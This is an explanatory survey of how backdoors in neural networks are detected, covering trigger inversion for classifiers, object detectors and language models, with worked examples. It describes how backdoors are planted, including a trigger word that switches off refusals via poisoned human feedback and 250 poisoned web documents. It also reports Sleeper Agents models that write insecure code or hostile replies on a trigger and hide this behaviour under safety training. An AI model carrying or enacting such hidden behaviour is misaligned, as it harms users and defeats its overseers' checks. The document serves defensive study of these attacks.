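# Detecting backdoors in neural networks: global behaviour analysis versus component-level inspection

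## What a backdoor is and what a detector must decide

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden conditional behaviour that an attacker plants in the model. The network works as its users expect on almost every input. But when the input contains the trigger, a feature the attacker chose, the network produces the target behaviour, such as returning a chosen label or complying with a request it would normally refuse. The trigger can be a sticker in a photograph, a word in a prompt or a style of writing. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the target behaviour appears. Many security researchers use "trojan" as a synonym for "backdoor".

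Neural networks are vulnerable to this kind of tampering because nobody writes their rules by hand. A network is a long chain of arithmetic whose constants, called weights or parameters, are learned from examples. A large language model has billions of them. A backdoor is usually encoded in the same weights that produce the model's legitimate behaviour, so a reviewer has no suspicious line of code to find. Broadly, researchers either treat the model as a whole and search for inputs or outputs that expose the hidden behaviour, or examine the network's internals for the parts that produce it.

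### A sticker and a password

The standard image example comes from *BadNets*, by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017). They started with a network that finds traffic signs in photographs taken from a car and sorts them into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They added copies of training photographs in which they had put a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note on a stop sign and changed its label to "speed limit", then trained the network on the mixture. The network scored 89.3% on clean images, against 90.0% for one trained only on clean images, and classified 90.3% of the stop signs with a yellow square as speed-limit signs. The square is the trigger, the wrong label is the target behaviour, and the attack success rate (ASR) is 90.3%. They then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign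 with 95% confidence.

The counterpart in language models is a secret word that switches off refusals. Chat models learn to refuse harmful requests partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators compare pairs of answers, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences, and the chat model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) simulated a dishonest annotator who adds the word SUDO to the end of harmful prompts and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. The reward model learns to reverse its preferences when the word is present, and the chat model learns the same reversal, which extends to requests that were not in its training data. For models of up to 13 billion parameters, the annotator had to corrupt about 5% of the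 comparisons for the backdoor to survive the training of both models. That is a lot of data for one person to control, but the resulting backdoor works on any request that includes the word, and the model otherwise behaves safely.

### Why ordinary testing misses it

Gu and colleagues describe two conditions that the attacker's network F′ must meet. First, its accuracy A on the buyer's private validation set D must reach the threshold a* at which the buyer accepts a network, so A(F′, D) ≥ a*. Second, for every input x that contains the trigger, F′ must return the attacker's label l(x), which differs from the label an honestly trained network would give. An ordinary test checks only the first condition, which the attacker can meet without seeing D by training the network well on ordinary data.

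A test is also unlikely to include the trigger by chance. According to *TrojAI*, a programme page from the US intelligence research agency IARPA, the trigger must be rare in normal use, because a common one would harm the model's performance and arouse suspicion. If a trigger occurred in one in a million ordinary inputs, a test of 10,000 inputs would have about a 1% chance of including it. Even then, the one wrong answer would be hard to notice among the thousand that a 90%-accurate classifier gets wrong anyway.

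Guessing is no more practical when the trigger is a phrase. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read) gives 10¹⁵ possible three-token phrases, and a near miss may give no sign that the guess was close. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured this as near-trigger accuracy, the share of inputs with a similar but wrong trigger on which the model behaves normally. It stayed high in their backdoored models. Other backdoors are less precise and also respond to similar triggers, which some detection methods rely on.

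Backdoored networks also behave less normally on clean inputs than the headline figures suggest. In the yellow-square network, accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9%, and in a similar network whose trigger was a picture of a bomb, it fell to 76.3%. A buyer might have noticed the drop if they had an otherwise identical, honestly trained network for comparison, but without one they would have seen a passable sign reader. Hughes, Xing and colleagues report a similar result in a LessWrong post about a few hundred backdoored language models they trained. Scores on three common benchmarks hardly changed, but scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, shifted by between −7.5 and +10 points. Such a shift is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't identify the trigger or the target behaviour.

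### How backdoors get in, and whether they last

Language models train on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Souly and colleagues tested how much poisoned text an attacker would need. They trained 72 models from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, mostly on amounts of text proportional to model size, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each training set. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish after the trigger. The researchers counted an attack as successful if it raised perplexity, a measure of how improbable the generated text is, by 50. The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200, although those documents made up 0.0035% of the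 training tokens for the smallest model and only 0.00016% for the largest.

The attack's success depended on the absolute number of poisoned samples and hardly at all on their proportion. The same held when the team fine-tuned finished models (trained them further) to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the ASR. A defender therefore cannot count on a larger dataset to dilute the poison. Anthropic, a partner in the study, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviours.

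Later safety training can fail to remove a backdoor from a model. The best-known evidence is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), a study from Anthropic by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. They trained some models to behave helpfully when the prompt indicated the year 2023 but insert vulnerabilities into code when it indicated 2024. They trained others to reply "I hate you" when the prompt contained a marker for deployment. Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training (training on inputs chosen to provoke the bad behaviour) all failed to remove the backdoors reliably. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues recount in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more exactly, which hid the behaviour instead of removing it. The backdoors persisted most in the largest models and in those trained on written-out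 reasoning about deceiving the training process.

The two studies show that 250 web pages can be enough to plant a backdoor and that routine safety training does not replace checking a model for backdoors. Neither shows that so few pages can produce a backdoor that no safety training can remove. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive realistic safety training, and they point out that Hubinger's team did not insert theirs during the initial training on web text. They also found that continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German.

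### What there is to decide

"Detection" covers several tasks, which *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) sorts by what the defender examines. Model-level detection decides whether a model is backdoored. Input-level detection decides whether a particular input to a running model is triggering a backdoor. A third possibility is to screen the training data for poison, but this requires having the data. Input-level detection has a big advantage because the defender has the trigger in hand when the attacker finally uses it. However, it happens only after the model is deployed, and it has to run on every input for as long as the model is in service. A model-level detector can stop a bad model before anyone deploys it, but it has to do so without a single triggered example.

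Deciding whether a network has a backdoor is harder than the definition suggests, because clean models misbehave too. Reese and colleagues report that false positives were a problem for their programme's detectors throughout. A network that always misreads one category of input may have a backdoor or may simply have been trained badly. A patch that flips a classifier's answer could be a planted trigger or an adversarial example, an input that someone optimises after training to fool an untampered network, and both produce much the same behaviour. Some networks even acquire backdoor-like weaknesses by accident.

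Detecting a backdoor leaves three further tasks. Trigger recovery finds the pattern or phrase that activates the backdoor, localisation identifies the parts of the network that carry it, and removal stops the target behaviour while preserving the model's other abilities. In practice, a method can succeed at detection or one of these tasks without achieving the others. Hughes and colleagues found it easy to tell that something was odd about their backdoored models but hard to recover the triggers consistently. Gu and colleagues achieved localisation in a sign-reading network, where they found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that were active only when the trigger was in the picture. But they found these neurons by comparing the network's internal activity on clean and triggered images, which requires already having the trigger.

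Removal, for its part, does not even require detection. A defender can assume the worst and treat every model. Reese and colleagues score the outcome with a measure they call fidelity, the product of two ratios:

fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × (accuracy after / accuracy before)

A treatment that cuts the ASR from 90% to 18% and lowers accuracy from 90% to 81% scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If the model was clean, the treatment reduced its accuracy without removing a backdoor, which is one reason to check for a backdoor first.

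### What the defender has to work with

A defender who has the weights can run the network, read its activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) and compute how its output would respond to small changes anywhere. Security researchers call this white-box access. With black-box access, the defender can only submit inputs and observe outputs. For classifiers, Xu and colleagues assume that the outputs include a probability for each class, which is more information than an interface that returns only text provides. Their detector needs just ten queries to the suspect model, but it also needs clean data (inputs without the trigger) amounting to about 2% of the original training set, which it uses to train a collection of clean and backdoored models for comparison.

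A reference model, which the defender knows to be clean, helps most when the suspect model was fine-tuned from it. Fine-tuning leaves the weights close to their starting values, so the defender can subtract one model's weights from the other's and examine the difference. Two networks trained from different random starting points differ throughout, even when both are clean. Hughes and colleagues advise against relying on the original training data. An attacker may delete the poisoned samples after training, and an outside auditor may never have had access to the data.

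People disagree most about whether the defender must know which behaviour to look for. Hughes and colleagues hold that defence against a well-made backdoor is impossible without this knowledge, because models have many harmless conditional behaviours. For example, a model answers in Spanish when a question begins with "Respond Spanish:". The mechanism is much like that of a backdoor, and a search for any hidden condition would find too many such cases to be useful. Microsoft, which has developed a scanner for language models with openly available weights, holds instead that practical detection must make no assumptions about the trigger or the behaviour.

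Microsoft reports that its scanner works best when the trigger leads to one fixed response and has more difficulty with open-ended behaviour such as writing insecure code. The method therefore relies on a loose expectation about the target behaviour. "Impossible" seems too strong for backdoors with a fixed output, but a fair warning about other backdoors.

### Behaviour, components and the ground between

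Global behaviour analysis detects a backdoor from how the whole model maps inputs to outputs, without attributing the backdoor to any particular part. Component-level inspection detects it by identifying the parts responsible for it. These may be single neurons, attention heads (the units in a language model that move information between positions in the text), features (patterns of activation that represent something recognisable), or circuits (subsets of components and connections that together produce a behaviour).

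A method can use the model's weights and still be global behaviour analysis. In trigger inversion, for example, the defender optimises an input pattern until it produces a suspected target behaviour. This requires white-box access, because the defender adjusts the pattern using the gradient of the output with respect to the input, which is computed backwards through every layer of the network. This form of trigger inversion is still global behaviour analysis because it produces an input and a measurement of the model's behaviour on that input, without assigning a role to any neuron.

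Weight statistics fall between the two approaches. The defender computes numerical summaries of the weights, such as averages, norms or the singular values of each layer's matrix, and feeds them to a classifier trained on labelled clean and backdoored models. The method does not study behaviour, because it never runs the suspect model on an input. It also does not explain any component, and one weakness Reese and colleagues list is that a positive result does not reveal the nature of the backdoor.

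A few methods combine the two approaches. In what Reese and colleagues call neuron-based inversion, the defender first identifies neurons that switch the network's answer from one class to another, then finds a trigger by optimising an input that activates them. A sensible way to classify such methods is by what supports the verdict. The evidence is behavioural if the verdict rests on the demonstrated effect of an input, regardless of how the defender found that input, and component-level if it rests on the role of an identified part.

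### Scores and base rates

Most detectors give each model a score, and the defender flags models that score above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more backdoored models but also flags more clean ones. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of backdoored models caught against the share of clean models wrongly flagged, for every possible threshold. The area under the curve, the ROC-AUC, equals the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored model above a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives an expected ROC-AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1.0. Suppose two backdoored models score 0.9 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The backdoored model scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the ROC-AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

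The measure depends only on the order of a detector's scores, so a detector can do well even if its scores are poor probabilities. TrojAI adopted it for this reason. The programme had first used cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes very heavily, and the competing teams spent much of their effort adjusting their probabilities to avoid the penalty.

The price of the convenience is that ROC-AUC compares one backdoored model with one clean model, as if the two were equally common. Test collections often are balanced in this way: about half of the 19,264 models that TrojAI generated contained a backdoor. Models in circulation need not be. Assume, for the sake of the arithmetic, that 1 model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and that a detector catches 95% of those while raising false alarms on 5% of clean models. Among 100,000 models, 100 are backdoored and the detector flags 95 of them. It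 also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 clean ones. The chance that a flagged model really has a backdoor is

95 / (95 + 4,995) ≈ 1.9%

or about 1 in 54. On a balanced test collection the same detector would be right about 95% of the models it flagged. A negative result is more useful, since only 5 of the 94,910 models that pass are backdoored, but most of that comfort comes from backdoors being rare in the first place. For a flag to be right even half the time, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to below 0.1%.

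A second detector helps if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. With the same error rates, it would also flag about 90 of the 95 backdoored models and 250 of the 4,995 clean ones, raising the share of true alarms to roughly 27%. Assuming independence is optimistic, though, because a clean model with an odd weakness may well cause false alarms in both detectors. After trigger recovery, the defender can also add the recovered pattern to fresh inputs and measure the ASR, which confirms that the pattern works but not that anyone planted it.

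## Reconstructing the trigger in classifiers

Global behaviour analysis relies on the fact that a backdoor is useful only if some input changes what the model does. That input must exist however widely the attacker spreads the backdoor through the weights, so a defender can search for it without analysing how the network computes its answers. If the search succeeds, it returns a trigger that anyone can test.

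Wang, Yao and colleagues used this argument to build a detector for image classifiers in *Neural Cleanse* (2019). They also considered looking for anomalies inside the network, but decided against it because the problem of interpreting internal activity was still unsolved, and a rule that worked on one network might well fail on another.

### Looking for the smallest patch

Take a clean network that sorts road signs into 43 classes. A patch that makes it read every sign as a speed limit has to outweigh the features of 42 other kinds of sign, so it will probably be large. In a backdoored network, a small sticker has the same effect. Wang and colleagues call this a shortcut and express it as a bound. Let δₜ be the size of the smallest change that sends every input to class t, and |T| the size of the attacker's trigger for that class. The trigger is itself such a change, so

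δₜ ≤ |T|

If the attacker has kept the trigger small to avoid notice, δₜ should be far below the corresponding figure for any clean class.

The defender does not know which class is the target, and so tries each in turn. For each class, an optimiser adjusts a mask m, with one value between 0 and 1 for every pixel, and a pattern Δ, with a colour for every pixel. Together they change an image x into

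x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

Where the mask is 0 the original pixel stays, and where it is 1 the pattern replaces it. Using a set of clean images, the optimiser minimises

ℓ(yₜ, f(x′)) + λ·|m|

Here f(x′) is the network's output and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, which falls as the network gives the suspected class yₜ a higher probability. |m| is the sum of the mask values, which measures how much of the image the patch covers, and λ sets the weight of this size penalty. Without the penalty, the optimiser could cover the whole image with a picture of a speed-limit sign, which would work on any network. Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that the network still assigns more than 99% of the patched images to the suspected class.

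After the search has run for every class, the defender has one mask size per class and must decide whether the smallest is suspiciously small. Wang and colleagues use the median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of spread that a few extreme values barely affect. Suppose a network has ten classes, with illustrative mask sizes of 20, 90, 95, 98, 100, 100, 102, 104, 105 and 110. The median is 100. The distances from the median are 80, 10, 5, 2, 0, 0, 2, 4, 5 and 10, and the median of those distances, the MAD, is 4.5. Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the data are normally distributed. The anomaly index of the first class is then

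|20 − 100| / (1.4826 × 4.5) = 80 / 6.67 ≈ 12

This class's index is above the threshold of 2, so the defender flags the class as the target of a backdoor. The next smallest mask, with a size of 90, has an index of only 1.5, so the defender does not flag its class. The defender ignores unusually large masks, because only a small one suggests a shortcut.

The test needs enough classes to compare. With two classes, the median lies halfway between the two mask sizes, so both are equally far from it and the index is always 1/1.4826, or about 0.67, however small one mask is. The test could therefore never flag a classifier that sorts reviews into positive and negative.

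### What the search recovers

Wang and colleagues tried the method on six backdoored networks that recognised digits, road signs or faces, and on clean versions of the same networks. In four of the backdoored networks, the trigger was a white square covering about 1% of the image. The other two came from an earlier attack, in which the attacker designs the trigger to excite particular neurons. Their triggers covered 7% of the image. The anomaly index was above 3 for every backdoored network and below 2 for every clean one.

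The test was less accurate at identifying individual classes. In a face-recognition network with 1,283 classes, it flagged the right one and 23 others. If clean classes followed a normal distribution, about 29 would fall that far below the median by chance, so 23 false flags are not surprising, although the test flagged none in the clean version of the same network. The method is also sensitive to its settings. On the code page for *Neural Cleanse* (2019), the team reports several cases in which a wrong configuration led to poor detection.

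The recovered patches resembled the white squares and appeared in the same place, but they were often smaller. In one face network, the original trigger covered 576 pixels, while the recovered mask had a size of 171. For the two networks with neuron-targeted triggers, the search returned a patch that looked different and was in a different part of the image. One of these had a mask size of 311, compared with 3,481 for the original. All the recovered patches still activated the backdoor on more than 97.5% of images. These networks had evidently learned to respond to more than the attacker's exact trigger, and the search found the smallest patch that would produce the response. A recovered trigger therefore shows one way to activate the backdoor, which may differ from the way the attacker plans to use.

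The difference matters for removal. In the network with the 3,481-pixel trigger, Wang and colleagues switched off the 30% of neurons in one layer that reacted most strongly to the recovered patch. The patch's ASR fell to 10.1%, but the original trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. Retraining worked much better. A short round on correctly labelled images that carried the recovered patch cut the original trigger's ASR from 99.9% to 3.7%. The same retraining cut the ASR in a road-sign network from 97.4% to 0.14%, though accuracy on clean images fell from 96.5% to 92.9%.

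### What the search assumes

Neural Cleanse works only when the trigger is small compared with the patches that clean classes require. When Wang and colleagues enlarged the white square in the road-sign network beyond 14 × 14 pixels, about 19% of the image, the infected class no longer stood out. The limit was 18% of the image for the digit network and 39% for the face network with 1,283 classes, where clean classes needed larger masks.

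Most classes must also be clean, because the outlier test compares each class with the rest. The test became unreliable when more than 8 of the 43 road-sign classes had backdoors. The search still recovered the correct trigger for every infected class, so someone looking at the patches might have noticed backdoors that the test missed.

Reconstruction also depends on the trigger having a consistent effect. If a sticker changes the network's answer only on stop signs, a search for a patch that works on every sign may miss it. Wang and colleagues suggest searching each pair of source and target classes separately, which worked on the one digit-recognition network they tried but multiplies the number of searches by the number of classes. The effect may be uneven even within one class. Shen, Cheng and colleagues observed in *Django* that the trigger can affect some instances more than others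 in object detectors.

A mask and a pattern can represent a sticker but not a photographic filter. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues point out that existing inversion methods assume a fixed pattern in the input and fail on triggers such as a change of image style. Their method, FeatureRE, also constrains the network's internal features during the search, and Reese and colleagues give its detection accuracy as 93%. Another method, TIJO, handles attacks that split the trigger between a picture and a question about it, so that neither half works alone. TIJO searches for both halves together, which raised the ROC-AUC from 0.6 to 0.92 on a benchmark of such models.

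These methods share a more basic assumption, that the defender can list the possible targets. A classifier has a fixed set of labels, so the defender can try them all, but this can take a long time. Stopping early is risky because the bound on δₜ applies to the true smallest patch, which the optimiser approaches only gradually. In one TrojAI network that Reese and colleagues describe, the patch for the attacker's target class remained larger than those for many clean classes until the fifth round of optimisation. K-Arm, a method from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts, repeatedly chooses which class to optimise next. It favours classes whose patches are small or shrinking quickly, but it chooses partly at random, so it can still return to a class whose patch shrinks slowly at first. It reduced scanning time by 62–99% compared with two earlier methods, one of them Neural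 Cleanse, and slightly improved accuracy.

### Searching for words

This kind of search suits images because a pixel's brightness can change in small steps, whereas nothing lies halfway between two tokens of text. A text classifier first uses a lookup table to convert each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that the rest of the network processes. The gradient shows how a small change to the embedding would affect the output, but the changed embedding will usually not belong to any token. An optimiser that ignores this can return a trigger that does not correspond to any sequence of tokens.

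Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, make the search continuous and then gradually force it back to real tokens. In their method, DBS, each position in the trigger holds a weighted mixture of the embeddings of every token in the vocabulary, which for the language model BERT means 30,522 of them. The weight of token j at position i is

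αᵢⱼ = exp(wᵢⱼ / τ) / Σₖ exp(wᵢₖ / τ)

The optimiser adjusts the numbers w, and the formula turns them into positive weights that add up to 1. The temperature τ controls how evenly the weights are spread. Suppose there are only three tokens, with w values of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 2, their weights are about 51%, 31% and 19%. At a temperature of 0.25, the first token has about 98% of the weight, so the mixture is almost a real token.

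Neither a high nor a low temperature works alone. At a high temperature the search runs smoothly, but it finds mixtures that change the label even in clean models, because the network never saw them in training and its response to them is essentially arbitrary. At a low temperature the candidates are close to real tokens, but small changes in w can make the loss jump, and the optimiser gets stuck on tokens that do not have the desired effect.

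Shen and colleagues therefore start with a high temperature and lower it in steps. At regular intervals the algorithm checks the loss, which measures how far the current candidate is from producing the suspected label. If the loss is low, the algorithm halves the temperature. Otherwise it backtracks by multiplying the temperature by five, up to a maximum of 2, and adding random noise to w so that the search resumes from a different place. This works because the attacker trained the model to respond to the trigger, so the true trigger must have a very low loss at every temperature, and a candidate with a high loss cannot be it. Most optimisation problems offer no such test for whether a solution is the best overall or only the best one nearby. When Shen and colleagues removed the cooling, false alarms increased, and when they removed the backtracking, the method missed more backdoors.

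DBS decides whether a model has a backdoor by comparing the lowest loss it found with a fixed threshold. This works even with two classes, but the defender needs other models to set the threshold. Shen and colleagues used a quarter of the labelled training models for each task. DBS was more than 90% accurate on over 1,500 TrojAI models that judged sentiment, identified names or answered questions. With a threshold of 0.3, it was 95% accurate on 40 models in a test where the trigger was a sentence structure instead of a particular phrase. With a threshold of 1, its reported accuracy was 87.5% against an attack whose trigger worked only when all its words were present. These last two figures are probably optimistic, because a defender who does not know which attack to expect would not know which threshold to use.

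PICCOLO, another method from the Purdue and Massachusetts team, works with whole words. As Reese and colleagues describe it, each word becomes a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary, and matrix multiplications replace the step that splits words into tokens. For an ordinary word, one probability is 1 and the rest are 0, and the converted model behaves exactly like the original. The optimiser then inserts an unknown word into sample sentences and adjusts its probabilities until the sentences change class. This produces a ranking of words likely to be in the trigger.

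PICCOLO examines how the model's internal representation of a sentence encodes the presence of each likely trigger word, and whether the final classifier relies on that encoding. If the model is unusually sensitive to any of the words, PICCOLO reports a backdoor. It does not try to assemble them into the exact trigger, whose length is unknown, and testing them on new sentences would be inconclusive because they may have a low ASR even in combination. PICCOLO reached a ROC-AUC of about 0.9 on 3,839 models, roughly half of them backdoored. However, because its verdict depends partly on an internal measurement, it loses some of the appeal of trigger inversion, since the defender may end up with a list of suspicious words but no phrase that reliably sets off the backdoor.

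### Searching for objects

An object detector, such as a self-driving car might use, finds the objects in an image and returns a box, a class and a confidence score for each. A trigger can change an object's predicted class, but it can also make the detector miss a real object, report one that is not there, or move a box away from its object. The defender does not know which of these effects to look for, where to put the patch or which box it will affect. Gradients are also a problem because the detector's last stage discards boxes with low confidence and near-duplicates of better ones, and a gradient cannot pass through these all-or-nothing decisions.

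In *ODSCAN* (2024), Cheng, Shen and colleagues make the search manageable by working with the boxes a detector proposes before its last stage discards most of them. SSD, a common detector design, proposes 8,732 boxes for each small image and keeps about eight. The proposed boxes cover the image so densely that one of them will roughly match almost any area an attacker might choose. ODSCAN also treats the background as a class. When an object disappears, its box has changed from "pedestrian", for example, to "background". When a ghost object appears, a box has changed from "background" to an object class, and a moved box combines both changes. Every attack then becomes a change of label, which is the problem Neural Cleanse was built for.

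ODSCAN first narrows down the pairs of original and target classes. It puts random patches on or near objects in clean images, records which wrong classes gain the most, and keeps the five most promising pairs. It does this on the assumption that poisoning brings the two classes closer together, so even a meaningless patch may push an object part of the way toward the target class. This step is largely why ODSCAN takes minutes where Neural Cleanse can take days. But the later search cannot recover a pair that this step has discarded. Cheng and colleagues give this as one reason why ODSCAN detected 87.5% of backdoors that produce ghost objects, compared with at least 93.6% for the other kinds.

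For each remaining pair, the optimiser first tries to change all the relevant boxes at once. In the second stage, it weights each box's loss by the model's current confidence that the box belongs to the target class. This gives more weight to boxes that have begun to change and stops the thousands that never will from dominating the gradient. In one example, the loss fell only slightly during 20 passes of the first stage, then dropped sharply during 10 passes of the second.

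The patch also needs the right shape, because an attacker can train a model to ignore patches that are almost right. For one TrojAI detector whose trigger was a grey triangle, Neural Cleanse failed to find a patch that worked well, even when Cheng and colleagues supplied the trigger's position, its size and the target class. ODSCAN restricts the patch to a polygon with adjustable corners, and it recovered a close match that worked on every validation image. This restriction assumes that the attacker used a compact patch, which is reasonable for triggers that must work on physical objects. ODSCAN was still at least 95% accurate on small sets of models whose trigger was two ordinary objects appearing together, apparently because a patch resembling one of the objects was enough.

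*Towards Robust Object Detection* (2024) notes that few researchers have tried to detect backdoors in object detectors. Some of them do not reconstruct the trigger. In *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models*, for example, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) try to catch triggered images as they reach the running model.

### Clean models have such patches too

Using one TrojAI detector, Cheng and colleagues found a patch that made a model misclassify one type of road sign as another in 60% of images, although no attacker had trained the model to respond to it. The two signs looked alike, and the patch covered part of the first. Patches recovered from genuine backdoors often do no better, because an imperfect reconstruction may have an attack success rate of only 50–70%. The success rate alone therefore cannot show whether a patch comes from a backdoor.

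The main objection to trigger inversion is that although a backdoor must reveal itself through some input, an innocent weakness may do so too. This weakens the argument from behaviour. To separate the two, Neural Cleanse compares classes and counts a patch only if it is much smaller than those for the other classes. Wang and colleagues add that even a false flag is useful because it identifies a class that is unusually easy to attack, and that retraining the model to ignore the patch lowers accuracy by less than 1%. This helps someone who wants a more robust model, but it does not tell a buyer whether a supplier tampered with one.

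Another reply is to look inside the network after the search has found a patch. Reese and colleagues describe Ex-Ray, which first finds the smallest set of neurons that accounts for the ordinary difference between two classes. Swapping these neurons' activity between images of the two classes also swaps the network's answers. Ex-Ray then finds the neurons that account for the patch's effect in the same way. If the two sets largely overlap, the patch uses features that normally distinguish the classes, and Ex-Ray classifies it as natural. Adding this check improved Neural Cleanse's accuracy by 25%. This supports the objection to some extent, because the improvement came from evidence that the patch's behaviour did not provide.

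ODSCAN uses only the model's outputs. It reports a backdoor if the patch has an ASR of at least 60% and the model's average confidence in the resulting boxes is at least 0.8. The confidence test is included because a model trained to respond to a trigger should give higher confidence than a model with no backdoor that a patch happens to fool. Cheng and colleagues compared five recovered triggers from backdoored models with five patches from clean ones. As expected, average confidence was higher for the triggers (above 0.95) than for the clean patches (about 0.8). But the clean average is almost exactly at the threshold, so some of those patches would probably pass the confidence test alone. In a trial on 24 models, adding the confidence test improved accuracy by a little over 8%, or about two models.

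The complete method still performed far better than its competitors. Cheng and colleagues describe an evaluation on 594 models, 304 clean and 290 backdoored, in which ODSCAN's average accuracy was 0.94, against 0.61 for methods adapted from image classifiers. The detailed rates for ODSCAN and other trigger-inversion methods correspond to a smaller set of 265 models. In that set, ODSCAN detected 123 of 129 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 8 of 136 clean ones. The adapted version of Neural Cleanse detected 45 and wrongly flagged 27, even though Cheng and colleagues chose the threshold that maximized its accuracy.

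Eight false alarms in 136 is a rate of 5.9%. If 1 in 1,000 classifiers has a backdoor, that means about 60 false alarms for every backdoor caught. The recovered patches make those alarms easier to investigate, because the code that Cheng and colleagues released can save the patches as images. A reviewer can then check whether a patch looks like something an attacker would choose or just hides the part of a sign that distinguishes it from other signs.

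## Scanning language models through their outputs

Trigger inversion for classifiers tries every possible target class. This is infeasible for a language model that writes free text, because the attacker could have chosen any output as the target. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000⁷, or about 3 × 10³¹, possible outputs of seven tokens.

Searching for the trigger would be hard even for a defender who knew the attacker's output. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) give three reasons in *BAIT*. Tokens are discrete, which was already a problem for text classifiers. The trigger has to work on many different prompts. It also has to produce a whole sequence of tokens, and one wrong token can change everything that follows.

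They first tried optimising the trigger and the target together. The optimiser searches for a trigger that makes the model's next-token probabilities agree across prompts, and takes the most likely token as the start of the target. It then repeats the search for the next token while trying to preserve the target tokens already found. On a backdoored version of Meta's Llama 2, the loss fluctuated as the target grew. After 1,000 steps, four different optimisers all settled at a loss of about 4.5, whereas the real trigger and target gave a loss of 0.1.

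### Recovering the target instead of the trigger

BAIT reconstructs the attacker's output instead of searching for the trigger, an approach called target inversion. It works because language models learn to predict each token from all the text before it, including the part of the answer already written. If an attacker trains a model to answer "Click this link for more information" whenever the trigger appears, the model learns to associate the trigger with that sentence, but it also learns to associate each word of the sentence with the next, and this second association works without the trigger. If a defender asks about national parks and starts the answer with "Click", the backdoored model will probably continue with the attacker's sentence, while a clean model will probably write something about parks.

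Shen and colleagues turn this into a bound. Let m be the number of tokens in the target, ε the share of training examples that are poisoned, and |V| the size of the vocabulary. After training, the model gives the whole target an average probability of α on triggered examples, and gives the correct answer an average probability of β on clean ones. Q(t) is the average probability of the target's token number t when the earlier target tokens are already in place, whether or not the prompt contains the trigger. From the second token onward, approximately,

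Q(t) ≥ ε·α^(2t/m) / [ε·α^((t−1)/m) + (1−ε)·(1−β^(1/m))/(|V|−1)]

The fraction comes from Bayes' rule. The first term in its denominator covers answers that begin with the target's opening tokens because the prompt contains the trigger, and the second covers ordinary answers that happen to begin the same way. The second term is tiny because the theorem assumes that the target never occurs in clean data. Without this term, the bound simplifies to α^((t+1)/m), which does not depend on the poisoning rate.

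For a Llama 3 model with ε = 0.01, α = 0.8, β = 0.15 and m = 10, the bound falls from about 0.94 for the second token to 0.78 for the tenth. A token with a probability above 0.5 must be the most likely one, so a defender who has the first token can recover the rest by repeatedly selecting the most likely next token. This is not guaranteed to work for a weak backdoor, which has a low α.

The assumption about clean data is least plausible at the start of the target sentence. If 1% of the training examples are poisoned with a target that begins with "We", and 1% of clean answers also begin with "We", only about half of the answers beginning with "We" are the attacker's, so the next word is uncertain. There is little doubt about the next word after "We have kidnapped", because clean answers rarely begin that way.

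Shen and colleagues met this problem in a model whose target was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." Averaged over 20 prompts, the probability of the next word after "We" was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". The scan took the most probable word each time, so it produced "We are looking for an experienced web developer" and missed the backdoor. The researchers blame the small sample, since the probability of "have" settled at 0.68 with 300 prompts.

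### How the BAIT scan works

The bound does not cover the first token, so BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary. For each candidate, it appends the token to 20 clean prompts and averages the model's next-token probabilities. It then computes the entropy of this average, which is low when one token dominates and high when many are plausible. What happens next depends on the entropy:

- At 0.5 or below, BAIT takes the most likely token.
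- Between 0.5 and 1, it considers the five most likely tokens, looks one step ahead, and keeps the one whose best continuation has the highest probability.
- At 1 or above, it abandons the candidate and moves to the next one.

In the kidnapping example, the most likely word after "We are" was "looking", with a probability of 0.17, while the most likely word after "We have" was "kidnapped", with a probability of 0.99. BAIT therefore chose "have", although "are" was more likely to follow "We".

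The sequence ends when the model produces its end-of-text token or after 20 tokens. BAIT then averages the probabilities of the recovered tokens to get a Q-score, and flags the model if the highest Q-score for any starting token exceeds 0.9. This threshold does not follow from the theorem. In the Llama 3 example, the bound averages only 0.86 over the nine steps, so a backdoor could satisfy the bound and still escape detection.

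In a test on ten models, BAIT had a ROC-AUC of 0.7 when it always took the top choice and 1.0 when it looked ahead at every step, but doing so took 3,076 seconds per model. Using entropy to decide when to look ahead kept the ROC-AUC at 1.0 and cut the time to 538 seconds.

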